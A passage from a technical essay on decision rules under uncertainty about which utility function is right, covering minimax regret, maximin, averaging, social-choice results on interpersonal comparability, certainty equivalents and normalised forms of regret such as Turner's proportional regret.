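Chernoff raised three objections to minimax regret in 1954. One was that differences in utility may not measure regret, because nobody had shown that falling from 5 to 3 is as bad as falling from 11 to 9. Another was that a tiny advantage in one state can outweigh a large one in another. For example, suppose three options have utilities (9.9, 10), (10, 0) and (20, −5) in two states. Their largest regrets are 10.1, 10 and 15, so minimax regret chooses (10, 0), which is better than (9.9, 10) by 0.1 in the first state and worse by 10 in the second.

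Menu dependence was the objection he considered very serious. He thought an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the rest. Minimax regret fails even a milder condition than menu independence, which requires that an option chosen from a large menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. For example, minimax regret chooses Z from X, Y, Z and V but not from X, Y and Z.

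Pairwise choices can even form a cycle. Let A = (0, 1, 3), B = (1, 3, 0) and C = (3, 0, 1), so that each row is the previous one with its first entry moved to the end.

| Menu | Largest regrets | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 2, B 3 | A |
| B and C | B 2, C 3 | B |
| C and A | C 2, A 3 | C |
| A, B and C | 3 each | tie |

An agent that started with A and received one offer at a time would swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, ending where it began. Each swap looks like an improvement if the agent compares only the option it holds with the one on offer. When all three options are available together, minimax regret ranks them as tied, as do maximin and averaging. Such cycles cannot occur with only two columns, because pairwise minimax regret then prefers the option with the higher total.

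One reply is that the alternatives have drawbacks too. Stoye (2011), in *Statistical decisions under ambiguity*, gave axioms for several of these rules within one framework and found that von Neumann–Morgenstern independence is the axiom that selects minimax regret over maximin. Here it means that an agent should choose as if the choice will count, even if a coin toss may make it irrelevant. Suppose that on heads viewers get the chosen feed and on tails they get a fixed alternative worth 0 under hypothesis 1 and 10 under hypothesis 2. The expected utilities are then X = (5, 5.5), Y = (3, 8) and Z = (1, 9.5). Maximin switches from Y to X, even though the choice of feed matters only on heads, when the options are the same as before. Minimax regret still selects Y.

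Independence is also a reason to accept column linearity. If A is a table of payoffs and b is a row of constants, tossing a coin between A and a fixed option that pays b gives the table (A + b)/2. Tossing a coin between the shifted table A + b and a fixed option that pays zero gives the same table. By independence, A and A + b must both have the same ranking as this table, so adding b doesn't change the ranking. Critics who abandon minimax regret for maximin because of the example with V therefore give up independence to get menu independence. Averaging satisfies both, but critics who adopt it need a reason to treat the states as equally likely, or close to it.

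Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses failures of menu independence to identify ambiguity, meaning uncertainty without definite probabilities, in an agent's behaviour. An agent who minimises expected regret under one probability distribution over the states satisfies menu independence. The expected regret of an option is then the expected utility of having the best option on the menu in every state, minus the expected utility of the option itself. The first term is the same for every option, so minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected utility, and the menu has no influence. Puppe and Schlag describe a related rule, due to the economist Takashi Hayashi, that minimises the largest expected regret over a set of distributions. It becomes expected utility maximisation when the set has one member and ordinary minimax regret when it contains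 every distribution.

Stoye's account explains menu dependence, but it does not show that an agent *ought* to switch from Y to Z when V is added. That depends on whether an option the agent will not take can still be evidence of what is at stake. A defender of the switch can say that V shows 20 is achievable under hypothesis 2, so choosing Y risks missing out on 14, and that special row adjunction limits the damage because an option can matter only if it is the sole best one under some hypothesis. Chernoff's side can answer that V reaches 20 only by risking a disaster under hypothesis 1, and that the feeds the company might actually choose have not changed. We find Chernoff's side more convincing when somebody else controls the menu, because that person can steer the choice by proposing options that nobody would take.

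### What symmetry assumes

Most of the dispute has been about column linearity and row adjunction, and symmetry has received little attention. Puppe and Schlag show that symmetry contains a strong assumption. Milnor applied it to any pair of payoffs in any two states, which assumes that every state has the same set of possible payoffs. This is often false. For example, a firm might do worse in any recession than in any boom, whatever it decides.

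Maximin chooses (1, 10) over (0, 20) in their example. Suppose the only possible payoffs are 0 and 1 in the first state, and 10, 20 and 25 in the second. The lowest payoff is then always in the first state, so maximin ignores the second. A rule that instead applies maximin only to the good states, whenever there are any, chooses (0, 20). Puppe and Schlag point out that this rule also satisfies all of Milnor's axioms for maximin, so the axioms no longer single out maximin. Symmetry is the only axiom that compares payoffs across states, and it does not apply here because the two states have no possible payoffs in common.

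If both states can yield any of 0, 1, 10, 20 and 25, the rival rule fails. The acts (10, 25) and (25, 10) are then possible, and by symmetry they tie, but a rule that depended only on the second state would rank (10, 25) higher.

When every payoff in the good states exceeds every payoff in the bad ones, an agent can again ignore either group of states and still satisfy the axioms for minimax regret. This is surprising because minimax regret uses only differences within a state, which exist whether or not the payoffs overlap. The same result holds for maximin joy. Puppe and Schlag conclude that both rules need comparability across states. To choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, the agent has to treat a regret of 4 in one state as worse than a regret of 3 in another, and only symmetry justifies that comparison.

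Puppe and Schlag show that it is enough for outcomes to overlap partially across states, meaning that for any two states, the best outcome in one is strictly better than the worst outcome in the other. They also replace column linearity with independence for minimax regret. For maximin, they add a weaker form of independence that covers only mixtures with a payoff that is the same in every state. Under these conditions, each rule is again the only one that satisfies its axioms.

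The proof compresses all the payoffs into the range where the states overlap. Suppose the first state pays between 0 and 10 and the second between 8 and 30, so they overlap from 8 to 10. The proof replaces each option with a lottery that has a 4% chance of that option and a 96% chance of 9. A payoff of 0 becomes 8.64 and a payoff of 30 becomes 9.84, so every entry now lies in the overlap. By independence, the ranking stays the same, and since both states can produce all the new values, Milnor's original proof applies.

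It is not enough for the ranges to touch. If the first state can yield only 0 or 1 and the second only 1 or 20, either ranking of the acts (0, 20) and (1, 1) satisfies all the axioms.

Puppe and Schlag's economic example has unequal ranges with enough overlap. A firm competes with a rival for one customer, who will pay up to 4. The firm has a unit cost of 1 and sets a price from 0 to 4 without knowing the rival's price. The cheaper firm makes the sale, and equal prices split it. Each possible rival price is a state. Under maximin, prices 1, 2, 3 and 4 all tie, because the firm may earn nothing at any of them. Minimax regret selects 3, where the largest regret is 1/2. That regret occurs when the rival charges 2, because the firm could have shared the sale by charging 2 as well. Maximin joy leaves the same four prices tied as maximin does.

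### From states to utility hypotheses

The theorems are about tables of numbers, so they hold whatever the columns represent. But the reasons for accepting the axioms change when each column has its own utility function.

Column linearity becomes much harder to reject when a column shifts only because a utility function's zero point has changed. The $20 in Bonanno's table is real money, which offers a reason to reject the axiom there, but that reason does not apply here.

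Symmetry is harder to accept for hypotheses than for states. For states, it reflects the agent's ignorance, since the agent has no reason to treat one state differently from another. For hypotheses, it also implies that equal numbers in different columns stand for equal amounts, and ignorance about which hypothesis is correct does not justify this. For example, the options (2, 0) and (0, 2) tie by symmetry. If we double the numbers under hypothesis 2, the options become (2, 0) and (0, 4), and averaging and minimax regret both choose the second, although the preferences under each hypothesis have not changed.

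We also cannot check Puppe and Schlag's overlap condition in this setting. They could define overlap because one set of preferences covered the outcomes of all states. The utilities of the three feeds run from 2 to 10 under hypothesis 1 and from 1 to 9 under hypothesis 2, so the ranges overlap between 2 and 9. Adding 20 to every utility under hypothesis 2 changes its range to 21 to 29, which removes the overlap. If the zeros are arbitrary, neither table is more correct than the other. Shifts do not affect minimax regret, so for that rule we could always shift the columns until they overlap, but we would still have to specify how large a unit in one column is compared with a unit in the other.

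Maximin does not need units of utility, as long as levels are comparable. Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2008) note in *Characterizing cautious choice* that maximin depends only on the order of the payoffs, so a common order-preserving transformation, even a nonlinear one, does not change its choice. If all six utilities of the feeds are cubed, the lowest values become 1 for X, 216 for Y and 8 for Z, and maximin still chooses Y. The largest regrets become 728 for X, 784 for Y and 992 for Z, so minimax regret switches from Y to X. Minimax regret therefore does not simply need less information than maximin. Maskin gave a characterisation of maximin that relies on its invariance to such transformations and does not use von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. He found it a bit odd to base a theory of choice without probabilities on preferences that satisfy probabilistic axioms.

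How far the theorems apply therefore depends on what the agent can compare. If the hypotheses share a scale, as in Regan and Boutilier's procedure, both levels and differences may be comparable. Column linearity is then optional, and the agent can still use maximin. If only differences are comparable, column linearity is required and symmetry is still defensible, so the agent must choose between averaging and menu dependence. If neither levels nor differences are comparable, symmetry across the columns has no basis, and without it the axioms do not single out maximin, minimax regret or averaging.

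## What social choice theory says must be comparable across hypotheses

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's interests into one ranking of options. Much of the work since 1970 has been about which comparisons between people's utilities this requires. Like Milnor's theorems, the results apply to one agent with several utility hypotheses if we read each "person" as a hypothesis. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, note that the framework can be read as decision theory with several objectives, and that the numbers need not be anybody's utility. But the fairness argument for treating people symmetrically does not apply to hypotheses, because a hypothesis cannot be wronged.

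### Measurement assumptions as sets of transformations

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked how to turn a list of individual rankings into one overall ranking. In 1970 Amartya Sen replaced the rankings with utility functions, which hold more information, and stated explicitly how much of that information a rule may use. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, describes this method as partitioning all possible lists of utility functions into groups. The rule must give the same overall ranking for every list in a group, so it can use less information when the groups are larger.

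Transformations are the usual way to define the groups. If a utility function is *ordinal*, only the order of its values means anything, so any increasing function of it is just as good. If it is *cardinal*, we can also compare the sizes of gaps, so only positive affine transformations are allowed. Comparability across hypotheses then depends on how far the transformations of different hypotheses have to match:

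| Assumption | Each uᵢ may become | What we can compare across hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, non-comparable | φᵢ(uᵢ), with each φᵢ increasing | Nothing |
| Cardinal, non-comparable | aᵢ·uᵢ + bᵢ | Nothing |
| Level comparability | φ(uᵢ), with one increasing φ for all | How good options are |
| Unit comparability | a·uᵢ + bᵢ | How large gains and losses are |
| Full comparability | a·uᵢ + b | Both |
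| Ratio scale with full comparability | a·uᵢ | Both, and how many times as good one option is as another |

All multipliers are positive, and the second row is separate affine rescaling.

The earlier example scored three feeds, X = (10, 1), Y = (6, 6) and Z = (2, 9), under two hypotheses. Hypothesis 1 is that viewers value whatever holds their attention, and hypothesis 2 is that they value what they are later glad to have seen. Level comparability lets us say, for example, that X is better for viewers if hypothesis 1 is right than Y is if hypothesis 2 is right. Unit comparability lets us say that if we moved from Y to X, viewers would gain less under hypothesis 1 than they would lose under hypothesis 2 (4 against 5), even if we don't know how well either feed serves them. A ratio scale also needs a real zero, such as a feed that leaves viewers no better and no worse off. Without one, we can't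 say that Y is three times as good as Z under hypothesis 1.

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved that letting the hypotheses share a zero but keep separate units, so that each uᵢ may become aᵢ·uᵢ + b, is no better than having no comparability at all. With two hypotheses, adding 1 to both utility functions, doubling u₂, subtracting 1 from both, and halving u₂ leaves u₁ unchanged but raises u₂ by 1/2. Each step is allowed, so separate shifts are allowed too. This argument depends on the common shift b, so it fails if the zero marks something real, because b must then be 0.

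### What each rule needs

Maximin requires utility levels to be comparable across hypotheses. When each option's outcome is certain, it requires no other comparability, because applying the same increasing transformation to every utility function, such as the cubing in the previous section, doesn't change which option it selects.

This changes when the options include lotteries. A coin toss between X and Z has expected utilities (6, 5), so maximin prefers Y, whose lowest utility is 6. Cubing the utilities gives X = (1000, 1), Y = (216, 216) and Z = (8, 729). The coin toss then has expected utilities (504, 365), and maximin prefers it to Y. Cubing keeps the order of the feeds under each hypothesis but changes the preferences over lotteries. Under hypothesis 2, Y has a higher expected utility than the coin toss before cubing (6 against 5) and a lower one afterwards (216 against 365). The cubed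 functions are therefore different hypotheses. If each function represents preferences over lotteries, only affine maps preserve those preferences, and the earlier proof showed that maximin's ranking is then guaranteed to stay the same only when the same map is applied to every hypothesis.

With lotteries, comparing levels across hypotheses also makes their units comparable. Suppose an option worth 3 under hypothesis 1 is exactly as good as one worth 3 under hypothesis 2, and the same holds at 6. Any affine maps that preserve both matches must agree at 3 and at 6. Two points determine an affine map, so the maps are identical and the hypotheses share both a unit and a zero. When the numbers are expected utilities, maximin therefore needs everything that minimax regret needs, plus a common zero.

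Minimax regret and a weighted average of the utilities both need unit comparability, but the weights in an average can compensate for a change of scale. At equal weights, doubling hypothesis 2's utilities changes the choice from Y to Z, just as listing the hypothesis twice did earlier. Changing the weights to 2/3 and 1/3 restores the original ranking, so somebody who sets the weights by hand can correct for the units at the same time. If the weights are supposed to be probabilities, they should depend on the evidence and cannot also be adjusted for the units. A weight of 1/3 might mean that the hypothesis is improbable or that its utilities are on a larger scale, and the agent's choices do not show which. Plain minimax regret has no weights to adjust, although one could add some by multiplying each hypothesis's regrets by a constant.

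### Sen's impossibility theorem

What can an agent do if its hypotheses are cardinal but nothing is comparable across them? Arrow had proved an impossibility theorem for rankings, and Sen extended it to this case. As Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, states the result, no rule that turns every possible list of utility functions on three or more options into a complete and transitive ranking can satisfy all of these conditions:

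- **Pareto:** an option that is better under every hypothesis ranks higher.
- **Independence:** how two options rank depends only on the utilities of those two options.
- **No dictator:** no single hypothesis determines the ranking in every case.
- **Cardinal non-comparability:** separate affine rescaling never changes the ranking.

Independence is close to menu independence, but it rules out any influence from a third option's utilities, whether or not that option is on the menu.

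The proof first shows that cardinal information is useless here. Compare X = (10, 1) with Y = (6, 6). Under hypothesis 2, Y is better by 5. The map u/50 + 5.88 turns 1 into 5.9 and 6 into 6, so Y is now better by only 0.1. More generally, an affine map can send any two values to any other two in the same order. Independence lets the rule use only two values per hypothesis, so its ranking can depend on which option is better under each hypothesis but not on the size of the difference. Roberts makes the same point by noting that comparing gaps within one hypothesis requires at least three options, and independence forbids using the third.

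The rest of the argument is short if there are two hypotheses and we use a slightly stronger Pareto condition. Under this condition, an option that is at least as good under both hypotheses ranks at least as high, and strictly higher if it is better under one of them. Together with independence, this makes the names of the options irrelevant, as d'Aspremont and Gevers show by swapping utilities through a third option. The rule must then treat all pairs on which the hypotheses disagree in the same way, so it always follows hypothesis 1, always follows hypothesis 2, or ranks all such pairs as ties.

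Two options cannot tie when the hypotheses disagree about them. If they could, (2, 1) would tie with (1, 2), and (3, 1.5) would also tie with (1, 2), because the hypotheses disagree about both pairs in the same way. By transitivity, (3, 1.5) would then tie with (2, 1), although it is better under both hypotheses. The ranking must therefore follow the same hypothesis in every disagreement, which makes that hypothesis the dictator. Arrow's theorem extends this conclusion to any finite number of hypotheses.

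A dictatorial hypothesis is less objectionable than a dictatorial person because it wrongs nobody, but relying on one is still a poor way to handle uncertainty. The agent would follow one account of what viewers want in every disagreement, even when doing so meant a small gain under that account and a large loss under the other.

The next table shows which conditions each rule gives up:

| Rule | Pareto | Independence | No dictator | Ignores separate affine rescaling |
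|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow one hypothesis | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Maximin | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Sum of utilities | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Minimax regret | yes | no | yes | no |

Maximin and the sum each violate one condition, and only in part. Maximin is still unaffected by any common increasing transformation of the values, and the sum is still unaffected by separate shifts. Minimax regret violates two conditions. Because it depends on the other options on the menu, as the previous section describes, separate shifts don't affect it, but separate scalings do. Dividing each regret by the range of utilities on the menu would remove the effect of separate scalings too, so a rule that violates independence can satisfy the other three conditions.

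Baccelli reports that most current theorists see two ways out of the theorem, allowing comparisons or relaxing independence. He argues that relaxing independence also brings in comparisons. Minimax regret, for example, uses the rest of the menu to find the best option under each hypothesis, then treats those best options as equally good, with regret 0. That equality comes from options that independence would require the agent to ignore, not from any measurement.

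### Sums need units, and leximin needs levels

In a 1977 paper, d'Aspremont and Gevers worked out which rules are possible under each kind of comparability if we keep independence and the stronger Pareto condition and add symmetry. If only units are comparable, the sum of utilities is the only possible rule. They adapted the proof from Milnor's theorem on averaging.

If only levels are comparable, the result needs one further condition, *separability*, which matches Maskin's axiom that a hypothesis under which all the options are equally good has no influence. The possible rules then split into two extreme families. Suppose P = (4, 5) and Q = (3, 100), so that Q is worse under the hypothesis with the lower values and better under the one with the higher values. An increasing function can keep 3, 4 and 5 where they are and lower 100 to 5.1, so the rule must rank Q against P as it would rank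 (3, 5.1) against P, and the size of the gain makes no difference. The same argument turns any pair with this pattern into any other, and Pareto again rules out ties. So either the hypothesis with the lower values decides every such conflict, or the one with the higher values does.

The first family contains only leximin, the lexicographic version of maximin described earlier, and the other contains only leximax, which starts from the highest utility instead of the lowest. d'Aspremont and Gevers exclude leximax with a minimal equity axiom, which requires only that the rule not be leximax. Equity between hypotheses means little, so an agent would need another reason, such as caution, to prefer leximin.

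Maximin fails the stronger Pareto condition because it ranks (2, 5) and (2, 9) equally. It also fails separability, as the earlier example of a hypothesis worth 0 for every feed showed. Leximin is the rule closest to maximin that satisfies both. The sum of utilities also satisfies separability and the minimal equity axiom, so the characterisations of leximin and the sum differ only in what they take to be comparable. Given these axioms, the choice between averaging and worst-case reasoning depends on whether the agent can compare gains or levels.

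A rule may also be allowed to compare both utility levels and utility differences across hypotheses. D'Aspremont and Gevers thought this was the only natural assumption once any comparisons were allowed, but left open which further rules it would permit. *Ethics without numbers* (Nebel 2023) recounts Maskin's 1978 answer that if the rule must also be continuous, it has to rank options by the sum of their utilities. Leximin is not continuous. It ranks (2, 5) above (2, 4), but lowering the 2 in the first option by any amount reverses the order.

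Full comparability also limits how an agent's caution can vary. Roberts gives the example of a rule that ranks (10, 10) and (8, 14) equally. Halving all distances from 10 turns the second option into (9, 12), and doubling them turns it into (6, 18). Both are common affine maps that leave (10, 10) unchanged, so the rule must rank all four options equally. An agent limited to full comparability therefore cannot be more cautious about large disagreements between its hypotheses than about small ones. It also cannot become more cautious when every option is bad, because adding the same constant to every utility does not change how levels or gains compare.

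### Certainty equivalents as a common scale

Sen's theorem assumes that the hypotheses can disagree about anything. In some problems they agree about part of the domain, and that part can provide a common scale. Money is the standard case. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, studied an agent who chooses between lotteries over sums of money and is unsure how to value them. For each candidate utility function, the agent finds the lottery's *certainty equivalent*, the sure sum that is exactly as good as the lottery. It then ranks each lottery by the lowest of these sums:

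V(p) = minᵤ u⁻¹(Eₚ[u])

Here Eₚ[u] is the expected utility of lottery p, and u⁻¹ turns a utility back into a sum of money. Separate affine rescaling cannot change the result. Replace u with a·u + b, and the certainty equivalent c has to solve

a·u(c) + b = a·Eₚ[u] + b

The constants cancel, which leaves u(c) = Eₚ[u], the original equation.

For example, suppose lottery A pays $100 or $0 with equal chances, and B is a sure $30. Under hypothesis 1 utility is the amount of money x, and under hypothesis 2 it is √x. A's expected utility is 50 under hypothesis 1 and 5 under hypothesis 2, so its certainty equivalents are $50 and $25. B is worth $30 under both. The lowest certainty equivalents are $25 for A and $30 for B, so the agent takes B.

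Maccheroni's rule, maxmin under risk, instead takes the lowest expected utility, without converting it back into money. If we apply it to these two functions, the choice depends on how we have scaled them:

| What the agent compares | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest certainty equivalent | $25 | $30 | B, on any scale |
| Lowest expected utility, as given | 5 | 5.48 | B |
| The same, with hypothesis 2 multiplied by 10 | 50 | 30 | A |
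| The same, with both utilities 0 at $0 and 1 at $100 | 0.5 | 0.3 | A |
| The same, with both utilities 0 at $0 and 1 at $25 | 1 | 1.10 | B |

The fourth row uses a very common normalisation, in which each function runs from 0 at the worst outcome to 1 at the best. Between $0 and $100 the square-root curve lies above the straight line, so a sure $30 has its lowest value under hypothesis 1, which is risk-neutral. Maximin therefore chooses the gamble, even though it is meant to be cautious. Maccheroni's theorem avoids this problem because it derives the functions from a single ranking.

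According to *Single-crossing dominance* (2019), a cautious ranking like that of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues is the least risk-averse ranking that is at least as risk-averse as every hypothesis. In the example, the square-root function is more risk-averse than the linear one everywhere, so the agent follows hypothesis 2. With other sets of hypotheses, the agent may follow different hypotheses for different gambles. For example, suppose hypothesis 1 counts each dollar above $50 at half value, and hypothesis 2 does so only above $150. Under hypotheses 1 and 2 respectively, an even gamble between $0 and $100 has certainty equivalents of $37.50 and $50, and one between $100 and $200 has certainty equivalents of $150 and $137.50. The rule uses the lower figure for each gamble, which comes from hypothesis 1 for the first gamble and hypothesis 2 for the second.

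The main axiom behind the representation is *negative certainty independence*. If a lottery is at least as good as some sure sum, it stays at least as good when we mix both with the same third lottery. Mixing can therefore make the sure sum less attractive relative to the lottery, but not more. This allows for a special liking for certainty, which ordinary independence rules out. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also derive the rule from preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked, by completing the ranking cautiously.

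The rule's common scale depends on two assumptions. Every hypothesis must rank larger sure sums above smaller ones, or the certainty equivalents could not be compared. The agent must also treat a sure $25 as equally good whichever hypothesis is true, a level comparison that the agent has decided on, not measured. In A's case, no sum is as good as the lottery under both hypotheses. *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) notes that researchers usually pick one candidate with nice properties in such cases, and the lowest certainty equivalent is one such candidate.

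The rule also violates Sen's independence condition, since the certainty equivalent of A under hypothesis 2 depends on the utility of $25, which A never pays. It does satisfy menu independence, because the sums of money used as a scale are the same whatever is on the menu, so adding a lottery cannot change how two others rank. Minimax regret, by contrast, takes its reference points from the available options.

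For the three feeds there is no such scale, because the hypotheses rank them in opposite orders. The company would have to find something that both hypotheses value in the same direction, such as cash payments to viewers, and ask what size of payment would be as good as each feed under each hypothesis. Maccheroni's formula works without such agreement and applies to any kind of outcome, but the scales then have to come from somewhere else.

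### Rough comparisons

So far, each kind of comparison has been either exact or impossible. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) credits Sen (1970) with the first model of partial comparability. The model allows a range of possible conversion rates between utility scales and ranks one option above another only if every rate in the range supports that ranking. Some pairs of options may therefore be left unranked.

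Let one unit under hypothesis 2 be worth k units under hypothesis 1. The feeds' totals are then 10 + k for X, 6 + 6k for Y and 2 + 9k for Z. Y beats X when k > 0.8 and beats Z when k < 4/3, while X beats Z only when k < 1. If we know only that k lies between 0.9 and 1.2, we cannot rank X against Z, but we know that Y has the highest total. Minimax regret requires even less precision about k with these feeds, since it chooses Y for any k between 1/2 and 8/3.

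Pivato applies the same approach to levels. If one person and their family are healthy and safe while another's are dying of haemorrhagic fever, it is hard to deny that the first is better off, even if we could never rank two people in similar circumstances. He therefore assumes only a partial ordering of people's situations. The ordering must respect each person's own preferences. Also, for any situation of one person, there must be some situation of another person, possibly extreme, that ranks at least as high, and some situation that ranks at least as low. He shows that even such weak assumptions can narrow the options much further than the Pareto principle alone.

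For hypotheses, this means the company may be unable to say whether Y is better under hypothesis 1 than under hypothesis 2, but still be sure that a feed viewers would find harrowing under one hypothesis is worse than a good feed under the other. A few such judgements may be enough. Maximin chose Y for every shift of hypothesis 2 between −4 and 5, so the company only has to know that the shift between the two zeros lies in that range.

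Pivato suggests that the gaps could mean either that there is an exact comparison we do not know, or that there is nothing more to know. On the first reading, the agent can look for more evidence or put probabilities on k. On the second, more evidence cannot help, and if the choice changes within the range of k, the agent has to choose between the remaining options on other grounds.

### Nebel's objection to invariance conditions

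Doubling every number in a table of utilities can mean either that the unit has been halved or that everything is really twice as good. Sen noticed in 1977 that invariance conditions apply equally to both. Nebel thinks this undermines the usual case for them. A change of units should obviously make no difference, but it is unclear why a real change in value should make none.

He rebuilds the framework without numbers, replacing utilities with degrees of goodness that are related by facts such as "this gap is twice that gap". Without numbers, the invariance conditions can't be about changes of notation, so each becomes a claim about real changes. For instance, invariance to separate scaling would mean that if every difference between the feeds had mattered ten times as much under hypothesis 2, and nothing had changed under hypothesis 1, the company should still rank the feeds as before. That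 is much less obvious than the claim that units are arbitrary.

Once we drop the invariance conditions, some rules satisfy Pareto and independence, have no dictator and use no comparisons between hypotheses. One of Nebel's rules sets a reference gap for each person, measures each gain as a multiple of that person's gap, and adds up the multiples. The same method works for regret. Suppose the reference gaps are the current gap between Y and Z under hypothesis 1, which is 4, and the current gap between X and Y under hypothesis 2, which is 5. The regrets become (0, 1.6) for X, (1, 0.6) for Y and (2, 0) for Z, so Y has the smallest maximum. If we rewrite hypothesis 2 in units a tenth of the size, its reference gap becomes 50 and X's regret becomes 80, so the multiple is still 1.6. If instead the stakes under hypothesis 2 really grew tenfold, the reference gap would stay the same and X's regret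 would be 16 times that gap.

Nebel says this does not introduce a hidden comparison. In Nebel's analogy, we can say that one object is colder than boiling water and that another is heavier than a kilogram without implying that the first is colder than the second is heavy.

Nebel also considers how defenders of invariance could reply. They could appeal to a more general principle, that two situations with the same structure of value should receive the same ranking. One argument for this principle is that we could never tell such situations apart. We learn how good an option is by comparing it with others, and all those comparisons come out the same, so without the principle the correct ranking would be unknowable. Nebel answers that part of the ranking may well be unknowable, but we would still know some of it, for example wherever one option is better for everybody. We might even infer facts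 about value from a confident judgement about the ranking. A bolder argument is that there is no real difference between such situations, as some philosophers hold about a universe in which every mass is doubled. Nebel replies that the argument about mass relies on known physical laws, under which the doubling would be undetectable, whereas in ethics we are still trying to discover the laws. He concedes that a theory without special reference gaps is simpler, and that this counts in its favour.

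We think Nebel is right that incomparability does not by itself force an agent into dictatorship. But his reply about unknowable rankings works better for a theory of what is best than for an agent that has to choose a feed, because the agent needs to know the reference gaps. As Nebel points out, multiplying all the gaps by the same factor changes nothing, so with two hypotheses the agent needs only the ratio of one gap to the other. An agent that assumes unit comparability also needs a single number, the conversion rate k, which plays the same part in the calculation. Preferences over lotteries under each hypothesis determine neither the ratio nor k.

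The objection also doesn't help someone who applies minimax regret to whatever numbers happen to be in the table. Nebel himself calls it grotesque to pick one of the many utility functions that fit each person's bare ordering and then add the chosen functions together. He compares this to ranking objects by their mass in grams plus their height in inches.

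## Rules that survive both shifts and scalings, and what they give up

Nebel's reference gaps would remove the dependence on units, but somebody has to supply them. We could instead compute a gap for each hypothesis from the table of utilities, using a quantity that scales with that hypothesis's unit. When we divide the regrets under that hypothesis by this gap, the multiplier cancels.

### Dividing by the best option

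*Relative regret* divides regret by the utility of the best option on the menu. With mᵢ for the highest utility under hypothesis i,

relative regret: (mᵢ − uᵢ(x)) / mᵢ

Relative regret survives scalings but not shifts. Multiplying every uᵢ by a positive number a turns the ratio into a(mᵢ − uᵢ(x)) / (a·mᵢ), and the a cancels. Adding b to every uᵢ leaves the numerator the same but changes the denominator to mᵢ + b.

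For the three feeds X = (10, 1), Y = (6, 6) and Z = (2, 9), the relative regrets are (0, 0.89) for X, (0.4, 0.33) for Y and (0.8, 0) for Z, so the rule chooses Y. Multiplying the utilities under hypothesis 2 by 10 leaves these regrets unchanged. Adding 12 to them instead lowers X's relative regret from 8/9 to 8/21, or about 0.38, which is below Y's maximum of 0.4, so the rule switches to X.

Relative regret only makes sense if each hypothesis has a real zero and the best option's utility is above it. Subtracting 10 from the utilities under hypothesis 2 makes the feeds worth −9, −4 and −1. Their relative regrets become −8, −3 and 0, so the worst feed has the lowest relative regret.

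Database researchers use this measure to draw up shortlists. Qi, Zuo and colleagues (2018), in *K-Regret Queries Using Multiplicative Utility Functions*, describe a shop that can show only a few of its computers on the front page. Each option is a shortlist, and its utility to a customer is that of the best computer on it. For a customer who gives clock speed and brand recognition equal weight, the best computer on the list has a utility of 41.15 and the best in the database 45.85, a relative regret of about 10%. For a customer who puts 99% of the weight on clock speed, the utilities are 3.27 and 3.52, a relative regret of about 7%.

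Ordinary regret would be 4.7 for the first customer and 0.25 for the second. The first would dominate the worst case mainly because brand scores go up to 90 and clock speeds only to 3. The ratios remove this effect of scale but still depend on where zero is set on the brand scale. If the shop measured brand recognition from 50, the lowest score in the database, the ratios would rise to about 23% and 8%.

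### Dividing by the range

*Range-normalised regret* divides by the gap between the best and worst options on the menu. With lᵢ for the lowest utility under hypothesis i,

range-normalised regret: (mᵢ − uᵢ(x)) / (mᵢ − lᵢ)

Replacing uᵢ with a·uᵢ + b multiplies both differences by a, and b cancels within each difference. The ratio therefore stays the same when each utility function is shifted and rescaled separately. If a hypothesis values all the options equally, the ratio is 0/0, and we set it to 0.

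The rule that minimises the largest of these ratios is maximin in disguise. Rescale each hypothesis to run from 0 to 1 on the menu:

nᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − lᵢ) / (mᵢ − lᵢ)

Let nᵢ(x) be the utility of option x under function i, rescaled so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1. The range-normalised regret of x is 1 − nᵢ(x), so the option that minimises the maximum normalised regret also maximises the minimum nᵢ. Ordinary minimax regret is maximin after shifting each utility function so that its maximum is 0. Range normalisation also fixes each function's minimum, which leaves no freedom to shift or rescale it.

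| Feed | Utilities rescaled to 0–1 | Range-normalised regrets | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Y | (0.5, 0.625) | (0.5, 0.375) | 0.5 |
| Z | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |

The rule chooses Y however we shift or rescale the two hypotheses. Both ranges happen to be 8 in the original table, so the rule had to agree with minimax regret there. If the agent can randomise, it picks Y with probability 8/9 and X with probability 1/9, which lowers the largest expected value to 4/9. These probabilities no longer change with the units.

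With only two options, though, the rule produces a tie whenever the hypotheses rank them in opposite orders. If we remove Z, for example, Y is the worst feed under hypothesis 1 and X is the worst under hypothesis 2, so both have a largest regret of 1. The rule also produces a tie in the earlier choice between G and H, whether the weights sum to one or have length one.

This is unavoidable for any rule that is unaffected by separate rescaling, depends only on the menu, and treats all hypotheses alike and all options alike. With only two options, such a rule cannot compare the sizes of utility differences across hypotheses, as in the proof of Sen's theorem. On larger menus, an option that is worst under any hypothesis scores 1, however narrowly it is worst. The rule therefore cannot choose among the options unless at least one of them is never the worst.

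### Turner's proportional regret

Regan and Boutilier used ordinary regret to compare policies under uncertain reward functions. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a policy with a regret of 1 under a reward function R has a regret of 10 under 10R, although R and 10R have the same optimal policies. Relative regret does not satisfy Turner either, because its denominator changes when someone adds a constant to the rewards. Turner proposes *proportional regret*, which is range-normalised regret with every possible policy on the menu:

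proportional regret of π under R: (V* − V^π) / (V* − V^min)

Here V^π is the expected total reward of policy π from a given starting state, with later rewards discounted, and V* and V^min are the highest and lowest such totals that any policy gets from that state. When V* and V^min are equal, Turner sets the regret to 0.

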